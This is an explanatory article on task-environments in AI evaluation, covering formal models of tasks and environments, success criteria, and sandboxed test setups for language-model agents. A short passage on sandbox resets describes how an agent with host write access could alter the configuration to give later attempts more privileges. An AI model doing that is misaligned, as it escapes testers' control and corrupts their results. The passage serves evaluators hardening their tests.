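# Task-environments: the pair of task and environment that an intelligent system is tested against

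## What a task-environment is

A task-environment is a pair made up of a task and the environment in which an agent must do it. The term comes from artificial intelligence, where researchers use such pairs to test systems. The environment consists of the objects the agent can encounter and the rules by which those objects change. The task defines which outcomes count as success and which as failure. For a chess program, the environment is the board, the rules and the opponent, and the task is to win.

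The agent is the system under test. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) divides it into a body and a controller. The body, which may be physical or virtual, consists of sensors that read the environment and actuators that change it. The controller is the agent's "mind". It decides what to do and includes everything that changes as the agent learns, such as memories and know-how. A chess robot has cameras and a motorised arm for a body, while the body of a chess program on a server is only a channel that brings in the position and carries out the move.

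A state is the condition of the whole environment at one moment. In chess, it includes where every piece stands, whose turn it is, and who may still castle. A partial state specifies only some of this, such as "White is in checkmate", which is true of many positions. A run is the full sequence of states and actions produced when an agent acts in an environment. In *Intelligent Agents*, lecture slides on a textbook chapter by Michael Wooldridge, Payne (2013) writes a run as e₀, α₀, e₁, α₁, e₂ and so on, where each e is a state and each α is the action the agent takes in it. An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. A reward is a number the agent receives that puts a value on the current state or step, such as 1 for giving checkmate and 0 for everything else.

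One environment can support many tasks. Suppose an agent plays White in a chess game against an opponent who wants to win, and opens by moving the pawn in front of its king's bishop one square and then the pawn in front of its king's knight two squares. If Black has cleared a path for the queen, Black can give checkmate on the second move. The same run is a failure if the agent's task was to win, a complete success if its task was to lose, and about as bad as possible if its task was to make the game last, since no game of chess reaches checkmate sooner.

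The same task can also occur in different environments. Losing a game is easy against an opponent who plays to win and hard against one who is also trying to lose, where the opponent counts as part of the environment. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated car. The car starts at position 2 on a frictionless surface and must get past position 10 in under five seconds, with some of its 10 units of energy left. At full power it uses up its energy in one second, coasts the rest of the way and arrives after 2.863 seconds. This narrowly fails the energy condition, so a good policy cuts the power slightly earlier and still arrives with time to spare. Adding friction leaves the task unchanged, but a car that relies on coasting now slows down, and with enough friction it stops before reaching position 10.

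### From a term to a pair

The term "task environment" is older than its use for a pair of task and environment. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote computer programs to explain how people solve puzzles, used it in their 1971 article *Human Problem Solving* for one of two descriptions of a task. The task environment is the experimenter's objective description, which they call "the omniscient observer's way of describing the actual problem". The other description is the problem space, the solver's mental representation of the possible situations to search through.

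One of Simon and Newell's examples is a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT must be a correct sum, with the hint that D is 5. The other nine digits can be assigned to the other nine letters in 362,880 ways, and someone who tried five a minute would need about a month. Many people finish in ten minutes, and they fill in the letters in roughly the same order. Simon and Newell explain this largely by the structure of the puzzle rather than by facts about human minds. The right-hand column gives 5 + 5, so T must be 0 with 1 to carry, and each new digit makes some other column the easiest to work on next.

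Simon and Newell added the idea of describing a problem independently of whoever is solving it. They did not split that description into a task and an environment, and they used the term "task environment" inconsistently. In some passages, the puzzle DONALD + GERALD has a task environment of its own. In another, a person does one task and then gets a second "from the same environment", so the environment is something larger that many tasks share. *Problem Solving and Situated Cognition* (Kirsh, 2008) takes the term in the narrower sense, as the abstract structure of a problem, so chess is one task environment whether the pieces are wood, silver or images on a screen. Kirsh also concludes that a dog, a person and a snake that must all get past the same obstacle face different task environments, because they can do different things.

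Goodwin (1993), in *Formalizing Properties of Agents*, introduced separate formal descriptions of the agent, the task and the environment. Goodwin wanted to define terms such as "capable" and "reactive", which roboticists of the time applied to their machines without saying exactly what they meant. In this framework, any property of an agent depends on a task and on the environment where the agent is to do it. An agent is successful to the extent that it accomplishes the given task in the given environment. It is capable if it has the effectors which that task needs, so the same robot can be capable for one job and not for another. Goodwin also separated the controller from the "mechanism", meaning the body, so that a designer could swap either one and compare the results. As a rule of thumb, Goodwin counted as environment whatever was there before someone built the agent. Goodwin's formal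 record of a task includes the environment, along with the possible starting conditions and a method of evaluation, so task and environment are not yet two separate parts of a pair.

Wooldridge explicitly defines a task environment as a pair. In the notation of Payne's slides, the pair is ⟨Env, Ψ⟩, where Env is the environment and Ψ (the Greek letter psi) is a success predicate, a function that takes a run and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Because the two are separate, someone can keep Env and replace Ψ, as in the chess example above, where one game got three verdicts. Wooldridge was concerned more with design than with testing. People build agents to carry out tasks for them, and they want to specify what the agent should do without specifying how to do it.

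In 2015, *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems*, by Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, applied the idea to evaluation. It defined a task-environment as "the tuple task+environment" and called for a framework in which testers could build such pairs, take them apart and adjust them with predictable effects. In its sample program, an agent at (4, 10) must reach a goal at (3, 3). One group of lines gives the starting values and the dynamics, which mostly describe the environment. Another specifies when the task ends and what reward the agent gets. A tester can leave the task alone and edit the environment, for example by replacing the goal's fixed horizontal position with 4 + 3 sin(t), which makes the goal move back and forth. Even in this simple example, task and environment are not fully separate, because the reward formula, 10 at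 the goal and −1 anywhere else, is among the dynamics, and the task lines only refer to it.

The two 2016 papers used the pair to argue about how AI should be tested. Thórisson and colleagues called for a "task theory", a general account of how tasks and environments vary. They allowed the pair to include the agent's body but never its controller, because they feared that including the controller would lead researchers to keep confusing the learner with what it is learning. Bieger and colleagues used the same pair and asked what a tester can find out with it.

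The term also has a wider meaning, which can cause confusion. In their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use "task environment" for the combination of a performance measure, the environment, the actuators and the sensors. Liberty (2026), in *PEAS for Agent AI*, still presents this list, under its initials, to people who build AI agents. The performance measure corresponds to the task, and the actuators and sensors are the agent's body, so the two meanings differ mainly in how they group the same parts.

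### Three things that vary at once

Thórisson and colleagues point out that when someone assigns a task to an agent, the task, the environment and the agent may all be changing. The environment can act on its own, and working on the task affects the agent's memory and goals. A score depends on all three, so anyone who wants to credit it to the agent has to know what the task and the environment contributed.

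Suppose one chess program wins 70 games out of 100 and another wins 40. We can't tell from these figures which one plays better if the first program met weaker opponents, or if the second program's task was to prolong its games rather than win them. If the second program was learning as it played, its 40 wins came from a series of somewhat different agents, the last of which may play better than the first program.

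Bieger and colleagues make these dependencies explicit by writing a system's performance as P(X, A, K), where X is the task, A is the fixed part of the system and K is what the system knows at the time. For a learner, K depends on earlier training. If the system began with knowledge K₀ and trained on X from time t₀ to time tₙ, its performance is P(X, A, K(X, A, K₀, t₀:tₙ)). X appears twice because the system both trained on it and is tested on it. A score of "70 per cent", reported alone, does not specify the task, the system, its initial knowledge or its training.

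Simon and Newell noticed that the better a system adapts, the more its behaviour depends on the demands of the task environment and the less on its own internal characteristics. The order in which people solve DONALD + GERALD therefore reveals much more about the puzzle than about people. A system's limits show only when the environment is demanding enough to reach them, so I think it must follow that a perfect score on an easy test is mostly information about the test.

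Chance adds a further difficulty, because two agents in the same environment may still have different luck. Goodwin treated random events as a hidden part of the starting state, as though an oracle had written down the result of every future coin flip before the test began. No agent can read this record, but a tester can imagine two agents facing the same one, so that luck cannot explain a difference in their performance.

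Thórisson and colleagues use aeronautics as their model for how testing should work. An engineer designing an aeroplane to carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours can run simulations, change the wind speed or the descent angle, and see how the aeroplane responds. Wind speed is part of the environment and descent angle is part of the task, and the engineer can use physics to understand what a change in either one means. They criticize AI researchers for picking tasks case by case, without a comparable understanding of how one task relates to another.

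Thórisson and colleagues doubt that the field can solve this problem by giving every system the same task in the same environment. The test would have to suit every AI system and also distinguish between any two of them, which they call impossible. It would also go out of date as systems improved, and it would favor systems specialized for the test over the general ability that interests them. They begin by demanding that testers hold task and environment constant, but end by asking instead for enough knowledge of two different task-environment pairs to relate them to each other. Testers would then not need a single standard test, but they would need a theory that Thórisson and colleagues say does not exist yet.

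### The task, the message and the judge

The pair leaves out two things that every test has. The first is the task message, which tells the agent what its task is, even if only by hints. It can be a description of the goal, a stream of rewards, instructions in words, or in the extreme case nothing at all. The second is the judge, or grader, the program or person that applies the criteria for success to what the agent did and decides whether it has done the task.

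In chess, the task, what the program is told about it, and the judge's verdict can all differ. Suppose the task is to lose, but nobody tells the program, which plays to win as usual and does. It has failed by the criteria of the task, but this is no evidence that it would be bad at losing if it knew it was supposed to. Or suppose the task is to make the game last at least sixty moves, and the judge sees only the final position. The judge can confirm a checkmate but often cannot tell how long the game took, so the verdict can be wrong even if the task is well defined and the program was told it correctly.

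A message to an agent usually states only part of the task. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Designing Agents*, gives the example of a user asking a trading agent for all the information about resorts that may have unsanitary food practices. This request leaves much unspecified, and the agent cannot fill the gaps arbitrarily, because the user has preferences about those too.

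Bieger and colleagues note that an evaluator can look only at the end result, such as the final score of a tennis match or a completed multiple-choice form, or can study the behaviour that led to it. Looking only at the result is much easier but discards information. Goodwin counted something as a task only if an observer could tell whether the agent had done it. "Go outside and see if it is raining" does not qualify, because an observer who watches the agent get wet still cannot know whether it has registered the rain. Goodwin therefore changed the task so that the agent must open its umbrella if it is raining, which anyone can check.

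Researchers disagree about whether the message that tells an agent its task is part of the task. Thórisson and colleagues, in 2016, define a task as a problem assigned to an agent and count how it is communicated as part of the assignment, so changing the message changes the task. Bieger and colleagues, mostly the same people writing in the same year, define the task by its criteria alone. They let the way it is communicated depend on the system and on what the evaluator wants to learn. The second definition is more useful for testing because an experimenter can keep the criteria fixed, vary the message, and see what difference that makes.

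In classical AI planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions in advance, the program usually receives its task at the start, as a goal state. Most reinforcement learners, which improve by trial and error, get only sporadic hints about the task, in the form of values assigned to the current state.

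## The environment: objects, rules, states and the agent's body

However an agent learns what its task is, it has to carry the task out among particular objects that change by particular rules. Thórisson and colleagues describe these objects and rules formally, so that a tester can alter one piece and know exactly which piece it was. They start from a world, which is a tuple (an ordered list) of five parts:

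W = ⟨V, F, S₀, D, R⟩

V is the set of variables, one for everything in the world that can change or have a value. F is the dynamics, the world's "laws of nature", which turn its current state into the next one. S₀ is the initial state. D gives each variable a domain, the range of values it may take. R is a possibly empty set of invariants, conditions that hold in every state the world reaches.

In chess, V has a variable for each of the 64 squares and a few more for facts such as whose turn it is. A square's domain has thirteen values, because the square is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, six white and six black. S₀ is the opening position, and F carries out each move and passes the turn. R includes the invariant that each side has exactly one king. The domains alone would allow about 2 × 10⁷¹ arrangements of the board, including one with a white king on every square.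 A state is valid only if it satisfies every condition in R, so the invariant excludes that arrangement.

The dynamics are S(t + δ) = F(S(t)), where δ is the length of a time step, and they keep running whether or not the agent acts. It is often practical to split F into smaller functions that each read and change only a few variables. The function for a chess clock needs only the time left and whose turn it is, so a tester can speed up the clock without changing the rules for bishops.

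In a closed system, which nothing outside can influence, F and S₀ already determine the domains and invariants. If a chess program can submit only legal moves, the board will never be missing a king, so the tester doesn't need to specify that rule separately. In an open system, where changes can come from outside, the tester has to specify which changes are possible. A robot arm could sweep a king off the table, for example, and the simulated car described earlier needs an explicit range for its power for the same reason.

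### Partial states and slices of a world

A partial state fixes only some of the variables in V. It can also limit a measured quantity to a range, such as a temperature between 20 and 22 degrees. Thórisson and colleagues find partial states more practical than full ones because testers rarely know or care about every variable and no sensor is exact.

An environment consists of some of a world's variables, perhaps with narrower domains, and the dynamics and invariants that concern them. A tester can define different environments within one world for different tasks or agents and then examine where they overlap.

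The slice of the world treated as the environment should include everything relevant to completing the task, but Thórisson and colleagues offer no procedure for finding out what is relevant. For a chess robot, the world includes the street outside and the light in the room. A tester would leave out the street and might leave out the light. If the robot's camera can't tell a bishop from a pawn at dusk, leaving out the light is a mistake, and the tester will blame bad play for losses caused by poor light.

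### The agent-theory form

Wooldridge's agent theory, the source of the pair ⟨Env, Ψ⟩, describes an environment differently:

Env = ⟨E, e₀, Ac, τ⟩

E is the set of possible states, e₀ is the initial state and Ac is the set of actions. The function τ (tau) takes the whole run so far, ending with the agent's latest action, and returns the set of states that may come next. If this set is empty, the run is over.

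The main difference is that τ can use the whole history, while F uses only the current state. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. The board does not show how often a position has occurred, but τ can count the occurrences in the run. With F, the tester has to add variables to the state that record earlier positions. Goodwin similarly includes rates of change in the state of a ball in flight, because its next position depends on its velocity as well as its present position. A state that contains everything needed to predict the next one has the Markov property. Testers can always restore this property by storing more of the past, but the state may become very large.

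Because τ returns a set, it can also allow several possible next states, though it assigns them no probabilities. F returns a single state, so to include chance in W, a tester can add hidden variables that, like Goodwin's oracle, fix the outcome of every random event in advance.

However, Env gives states no internal structure, so the notation looks the same whether two states differ by one pawn or by the entire board. This makes it awkward to specify that a sensor reads only one coordinate, to add friction without changing anything else, or to measure how far apart two environments are. Env also alternates strictly between states and actions, so an environment that changes while the agent is thinking needs an extra action that stands for doing nothing. W doesn't need this action, because F updates the state whether or not the agent acts. W is better suited to building and adjusting tests,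 while Env is useful for general proofs about agents and environments, where the contents of a state do not matter.

### Why the body belongs to the environment

Thórisson and colleagues define the agent's body as B = ⟨V_S, V_A⟩, where V_S contains the environment variables that the controller can read directly and V_A contains those it can write to. The body adds no new variables. They reason that any physical system is part of the world, so sensors and actuators must be objects in it. F therefore applies to them as it does to everything else, for example when a camera lens gathers dust or a motor overheats.

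Because the environment includes the agent's body, only the controller is outside it. When a tester swaps controllers in the same body, the body therefore cannot explain a difference in their results. Giving the same controller a noisier camera or a slower arm counts as changing the task-environment.

Goodwin put sensors and effectors inside the agent instead. In this account, the controller is like a person shut in a room with a control panel, able only to see lights and press buttons. The button for the lifting motor has one effect when the motor's fuse is intact and another when it has burnt out, so a command is distinct from its effect on the world. Yet Goodwin's description of the external state includes the position of the agent's body, because an arm and a block cannot occupy the same space. The two accounts therefore cover the same physical facts and differ mostly in their labels.

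Whether the body counts as part of the agent or the environment matters in unusual cases. Goodwin asked whether a piece that breaks off a robot is still part of the agent. If the body is in the environment, the piece was part of the environment both before and after it broke off, and the controller has only lost some variables from V_S or V_A. Russell and Norvig count the body as part of both, because they include it in the task environment but also define an agent as a program plus an "architecture", the computing device with its sensors and actuators.

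It is also hard to say where the controller ends, because it runs on a physical machine. Thórisson and colleagues accept that deliberation takes time and energy, but the body B contains only what the controller reads and writes. If one of two chess programs wins on time because it runs on a faster computer, it isn't clear whether the computer belongs to the controller or to its surroundings.

With language models, the dispute is usually about the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and decides what text it receives. When a long task produces more text than the model can take in, one harness may discard the oldest part while another summarizes it. The harness resembles a sensor because it determines what reaches the model, but it also resembles memory, which belongs to the controller. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation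 Target*, conclude that testers have to declare where the tested system ends. Testers who want to compare models should give every model the same harness. If they want to compare complete systems, they can let each system use its own, but then they can't credit a better score to the model alone, since the harness may have contributed.

### A small environment, line by line

In the 2015 sample program by Thórisson and colleagues, an agent on a grid must reach a goal. The program is short enough to classify completely, and it describes everything with variables that depend on time.

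| Part of the program | Content | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Goal at gx = 3, gy = 3; agent at ax = 4, ay = 10 | Environment (S₀) |
| Dynamics: movement | ax(t) = ax(t − dt) + dx(t), and the same for ay; dx and dy are 0 unless the agent sets them | Environment (F) |
| Dynamics: reward | 10 if the agent is at the goal, otherwise −1 | Task |
| Terminals | The task ends when the reward is above 0 | Task |
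| Rewards | The agent receives the reward | Task |
| Observations | ax, ay, gx, gy | Body (V_S) |
| Controls | dx and dy, each −1, 0 or 1 | Body (V_A) |

The agent can move diagonally, so the shortest route takes seven steps. The agent earns −1 for each of the first six and 10 for the last, a total of 4. Moving the goal from (3, 3) to (8, 8) is hard to classify, because the goal's coordinates are part of the initial state but also determine where the agent has to go. The move changes the environment if the task is "reach the goal, wherever it is", but it changes the task if the task is "reach (3, 3)".

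Thórisson and colleagues show how a tester could edit this program to vary its properties. Making space continuous takes the most rewriting. The agent now chooses an angle between −π and π, and in each time step it moves by dt · cos(angle) horizontally and dt · sin(angle) vertically. It would almost never land exactly on the goal, so this change to the environment forces a change to the task, and the reward becomes 10 anywhere within a distance of 1 from the goal. The scores also come to depend on dt, because the agent still gets −1 for every step, however short. The fastest route earns −50 in total when dt is 0.1 and −597 when dt is 0.01, although the agent travels practically the same path in the same time.

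The swinging goal mentioned earlier, gx(t) = 4 + 3 sin(t), makes the environment dynamic, which for Russell and Norvig means that it can change while the agent is deliberating. They call chess with a clock "semidynamic" because the player's score can change during deliberation even though the board stays the same. The grid is deterministic even with a moving goal, because the current state, including the time, and the agent's action completely determine the next state. It would no longer be deterministic if a random gust sometimes pushed the agent sideways.

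The moving goal works only in the continuous version. On the original grid, with one step per unit of time, the agent's coordinates are always whole numbers, but the goal's horizontal position is never a whole number after the start, so the agent could never reach it. A tester who added the moving goal to the grid without loosening the reward would create an impossible task and might mistake every agent's failure for a lack of skill.

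Edits to the observations change how much the agent can see. An environment is fully observable if the sensors show its complete state at every moment, and effectively fully observable if they show everything relevant to choosing an action. In one edit by Thórisson and colleagues, the agent sees its own position one step late and sees the goal only on odd-numbered steps. How much harder this makes the task depends on the rest of the environment. An agent with a memory needs to see a stationary goal only once, but it has to predict where a moving goal will be. If it remembers its last move, it can also work out its present position from the late reading, unless random gusts are blowing.

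Controllability is the counterpart for actions. A tester can reduce it by delaying the controls or by letting one control temporarily block another, as when two movements of a robot share a motor. These edits change which policies work without changing the goal or the reward.

Russell and Norvig also distinguish known from unknown environments. The distinction describes what the agent or its designer knows about the rules, rather than the environment itself. A new video game may show its entire state on the screen while the player doesn't know what the buttons do.

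Thórisson and colleagues want every environment to be repeatable, including those with random events, so that testers can trace what happened. A program can repeat random events by reusing a seed, the number from which it computes its random sequence. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, has ten simulated sites and 1,800 tasks. Each task has a seed that determines the user profiles, catalogues and messages, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. Repeated runs may still differ because some of the tested agents are hosted on their developers' servers, where the same input may produce a different action. In practice, the results varied little.

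### A test environment for language models

Testers often give a language-model agent a container, an isolated set of files and programs that behaves much like a separate computer. Harbor's *Overview* describes a framework for running such tests, in which testers store the instruction, the environment and the test script in separate files. The instruction corresponds to the task message, and the test script to the judge.

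The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains another framework, Inspect. AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation covers most of what a tester needs to describe one of these environments in terms of W. The model runs outside the container, and Inspect sends the model's commands into it, so the controller is separate from the environment in practice as well as in theory.

| Part of the test | Place in W | How the tester sets it | What may still vary |
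|---|---|---|---|
| Files | V, with starting values in S₀ | Base image, copied files, setup script | Updates to the base image |
| Processes | V, changed by F | Limits on processors and memory | How strictly the host enforces the limits |
| Tools | Body (V_S and V_A) | Commands that the model may request | Output that is too long to show in full |
| Network | V and F, beyond the container | Off, open, or open to listed addresses only | Websites, packages, rate limits |
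| Clock | V | Usually copied from the host computer | Date and time of day |
| Reset | Return to S₀ | New container for each attempt | Anything stored outside the container |

The base image is the set of files from which a container starts. Inspect's default is a standard Python image, which it identifies by a name that the publisher can later move to a newer version, so the same configuration may produce a different S₀ a few months later. A tester can prevent this by specifying the image's digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents.

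The tools limit what the agent can observe. If a command produces more than 10 megabytes of output, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the end of it by default and still report that the command succeeded. The agent may therefore not know that part of the output is missing.

Inspect also turns the network off by default, but a custom configuration file replaces the default one completely. A tester who writes one only to set a memory limit, and forgets to repeat the line that turns off the network, accidentally gives the agent access to the internet. Harbor's *Network Policy* describes how a tester can allow full access while the agent's software is being installed, limit the agent to a few addresses during its attempt, and cut off the network for grading.

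AISI's documentation describes settings for processors, memory and the network, but none for the clock. Containers normally use the host computer's clock. If a task's files include a security certificate that expires in June, an agent tested in May and one tested in July face different environments, even though the files are identical.

AISI resets the environment by having Inspect create a new container for each attempt and clean it up afterwards. This cannot undo changes outside the container. An agent with write access to a folder on the host computer could alter the configuration file for later attempts and give them more privileges than the tester intended. The initial state of one attempt would then depend on what an agent did in an earlier one. Inspect blocks such access unless the tester explicitly allows it.

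### Variables that testers leave uncontrolled

The way an environment enforces memory limits is part of its dynamics and can affect the test result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic's scores did not match the public leaderboard, although the benchmark specifies processors and memory for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded its limit even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system had the same limits but tolerated brief excesses.

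Anthropic then ran the same model, harness and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the resource limits to no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under strict enforcement. Up to three times the specified resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent of attempts. The success rate hardly changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, so the agent was solving tasks it could not solve before.

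One task requires the agent to fit a statistical model. Some language models first install a large set of data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit it crashes the container before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory, so the memory limit partly determines which approach succeeds. The size of the effect depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing software, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because its model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but did not measure this formally.

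A time limit can have a larger effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench had run out of time. The proportion ranged from 18 per cent with one harness to 68 per cent with another. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when the limit was 32 times as long. The original scores had mostly measured how fast the two systems worked, but a reader could easily have taken the gap for a difference in what they can do.

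The outside world also changes after a benchmark's release. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, and in 12 of these the cause was at least partly a change in a software package, online service or website. They looked for such changes by rerunning each task's reference solution. If a solution that used to work now fails, the environment has changed. This catches only changes that affect the reference solution, so an agent that takes another route may run into others.

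Attempts can interfere with each other. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running many Terminal-Bench tasks at once and exceeding the rate limits of the sites from which the tasks download software. Whether one agent could install a package therefore depended on how many others were downloading at the same time. The Laguna team greatly reduced these download failures by storing copies of the software needed for seven tasks on its own systems.

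Poor records make such problems hard to find afterwards. In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), two systems failed on the same 28 prompts, and the records could not show whether the tasks were too hard, something the systems needed was unavailable, or their models shared a weakness. The paper's recommendations include fixing the versions, tools, permissions, resource limits and reset state, and recording why each run ended.

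Fixing everything has a disadvantage, however. Zhu and colleagues compare BrowseComp, whose questions agents answer by searching the live web, with BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed collection of documents. The fixed collection makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, but it does not show whether an agent can cope when search results change. A tester can find that out only by varying the results on purpose, and should report the variation.

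Terminal-Bench's maintainers now use version numbers to show what they have changed. For version 4.0, released in 2026, they ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that would not affect the scores, including eight hours for every task. They raise the first part of the version number when they change the tasks, instructions, tools or resources, and testers then have to run their agents again. They raise the second part when they have changed only the grading, so testers can regrade their existing attempts. They raise the third part for changes that leave old results usable, such as corrections to the documentation. If a package that a task downloads changes without the maintainers doing anything, the version number stays the same, so two scores with the same version number may come from different environments.

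## The task: criteria for success and failure

The rules of an environment determine which runs are possible. A task divides those runs into successes and failures, most simply by naming certain states. Thórisson and colleagues define a goal state as a partial state the agent should reach, and a failure state as one it should avoid. An atomic problem consists of an initial state, goal states and failure states. A solution is a sequence of actions that takes the environment through all the goal states and none of the failure states. A problem is closed if someone knows that it has a solution. A problem becomes a task when someone assigns it to an agent.

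Because a goal state is partial, the agent needs to reach only one of the many complete states that satisfy it. When a problem has several goal states, the agent must reach all of them, though not necessarily at the same time. For example, a robot that must visit the kitchen and the study has two goal states but can't be in both rooms at once.

Joining problems with "and", "or" and "not" produces larger ones. For example, a robot might have to fetch the red cup or the blue cup, and not break a plate on the way. Thórisson and colleagues list these operations but don't work out exactly what they apply to.

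### Why some tasks need whole runs

Suppose a house has a hall (H) with a kitchen (K) on one side and a study (S) on the other. A robot starts in the hall, and each move takes it to a neighbouring room. After four moves, there are four possible runs: HKHKH, HKHSH, HSHKH and HSHSH. All four end in the hall, so a criterion based only on the end state must pass all of them or fail all of them. It can't express the task "look in on the kitchen", which only HSHSH fails.

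A criterion based on which rooms the robot visited can distinguish more runs than one based on the end state. For example, it can count a run as a success only if the robot visited the kitchen, or only if it visited both side rooms. But it can't distinguish HKHSH from HSHKH, which contain the same rooms. If the robot is supposed to bring coffee from the kitchen to someone in the study, only HKHSH succeeds. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide the four runs into successes and failures. A criterion based on the end state can produce two of them, one based on the set of visited rooms can produce eight, and one based on the whole run can produce all sixteen.

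For this reason, Wooldridge's success predicate Ψ takes a whole run as input. For the coffee task, Ψ(r) = 1 if K occurs in the run r and S occurs later. A tester could instead add a variable to the state that records whether the robot is carrying coffee, but Ψ doesn't require changing the environment.

### Achievement, maintenance and their combinations

Two common kinds of predicate define achievement tasks and maintenance tasks. An achievement task, as Payne defines it, has a set G of good states, and a run succeeds if it contains at least one of them. A maintenance task has a set B of bad states, and a run succeeds if it contains none of them. For a thermostat, "warm the room to 20 degrees" is an achievement task, and "don't let the room fall below 18 degrees" is a maintenance task.

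For a single run, maintenance is the negation of achievement, since a run avoids B exactly when it does not reach B. Boolean tasks join such conditions with "and", "or" and "not", as in "visit the kitchen or the study, and never enter the bedroom". Success at a Boolean task depends only on which states the run contains, so in the small house these tasks can make the eight divisions based on visited rooms. The coffee task is not a Boolean task, because it depends on the order of states.

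A tester can easily confuse meeting each of two conditions with meeting both at once. *FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues) describes a software framework in which a goal consists of an object, a target value, a tolerance and a time window, and can have other goals as prerequisites. For the task of parking a car, it suggests a goal that the car's velocity be about zero, as a prerequisite for the goal that the car be in the right place. But once the agent has satisfied a goal, the framework treats it as satisfied from then on, unless something resets it. A car that starts from rest therefore satisfies the velocity goal before it moves, and can then complete the task by driving through the parking space at full speed. To prevent this, the tester needs a single goal state in which the car is both stopped and in the space.

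The tolerance raises a similar problem. Thorarensen and colleagues say it could be zero in a race, because the car only has to be at the finishing position once. This is true of a car that moves continuously, but their simulation advances in steps, so a car that moves 3 centimetres per step will almost certainly jump over the exact position of the line. A tester can avoid this by requiring the car to be beyond the line, as Thórisson and colleagues do in their car example.

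Thórisson and colleagues argue that achievement and maintenance are one kind of task with different settings. A physical state counts as reached only if it lasts long enough for something to detect it, so even an achievement task requires the agent to hold a state briefly. In general, the goal is for a condition to hold without interruption for a duration d within the window from time a to time b. For example, the condition might be a temperature between 20 and 22 degrees, and the window might run from 8:00 to 18:00. If d is one second, this is an achievement task. If d is ten hours, the agent must hold the temperature for the whole window, so it is a maintenance task. If d is one hour, the task is somewhere in between, and there is no natural point at which one kind becomes the other.

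This argument works as long as the window has an end. Without a deadline, a finite run can show that an agent has succeeded at an achievement task but can never show that it has failed, because it might still succeed later. A finite run can show that an agent has failed a maintenance task, because one bad state is enough, but can never show that it has succeeded. Some tasks that people care about have no deadline, though Thórisson and colleagues can reply that every realistic task should have one. Stewart's *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* gives the example of a web crawler that must never gain access to data for which it lacks security clearance. A test of this crawler has to stop at some point, so it can only test a shorter task, such as keeping out of the data for a month.

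### Every run, some run, or a share of runs

Ψ judges one run, but an agent in an environment with chance events can produce many different runs. Payne gives several ways to get from verdicts on runs to a verdict on the agent. Under the strictest, the agent succeeds only if Ψ(r) = 1 for every run r that it could produce. Under the most lenient, one such run is enough. Between them is the probability of success,

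P(Ψ | Ag, Env) = the sum of P(r | Ag, Env) over all runs r with Ψ(r) = 1,

where Ag is the agent and P(r | Ag, Env) is the probability that it produces run r. A tester can then require this to be at least some value p.

In one of Payne's examples, an agent on a small grid must go up twice and then right three times. Each move works as intended with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent slips to one side or the other. If the agent makes all five moves without checking where it is, it follows the intended path with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.32768. It can also slip onto another path that reaches the goal, with probability 0.1⁴ × 0.8 = 0.00008, so its total chance of success is about 0.328. The agent therefore meets the criterion if one successful run is enough or if the required probability is 0.3. It fails if every run must succeed or if the required probability is 0.5.

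The difference grows when a tester makes several attempts. Over ten independent attempts, this agent has about a 98 per cent chance of reaching the goal at least once, but only about a one in 70,000 chance of reaching it all ten times. Which figure matters depends on what the agent is for. One success is enough for a program that searches for a mathematical proof, because failed attempts don't make the proof any less valid, but an autopilot has to succeed every time.

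No number of successful attempts can prove that an agent succeeds on every run. An agent that fails one time in twenty still has nearly a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 60 times in a row. Success on every run is also slightly stricter than success with probability 1. For example, an agent that has to flip a coin until it gets heads succeeds with probability 1, but there is a possible run in which the coin comes up tails for ever.

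Judging agents instead of runs also changes how achievement relates to maintenance. A run either reaches B or avoids it, but an agent may be unable to guarantee either outcome. No agent can, for example, if a coin flip decides whether the environment enters B.

### Degrees of success

Ψ is a special case of a utility function, which can give a run any number instead of only 0 or 1. Payne's example is Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent pushes tiles into holes that appear and disappear at random. The utility of a run is the number of holes the agent filled divided by the number that appeared. An agent that fills nine holes out of ten gets 0.9. If the task were to fill every hole, that agent would get 0, the same as an agent that filled none.

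Because utility here is a ratio, an agent that fills the only hole in a run gets a higher utility than one that fills nine out of ten, and the utility is undefined if no hole appears. A tester who measures degrees of success has to decide how much each outcome is worth, whereas a pass-or-fail task only requires deciding which outcomes count as success.

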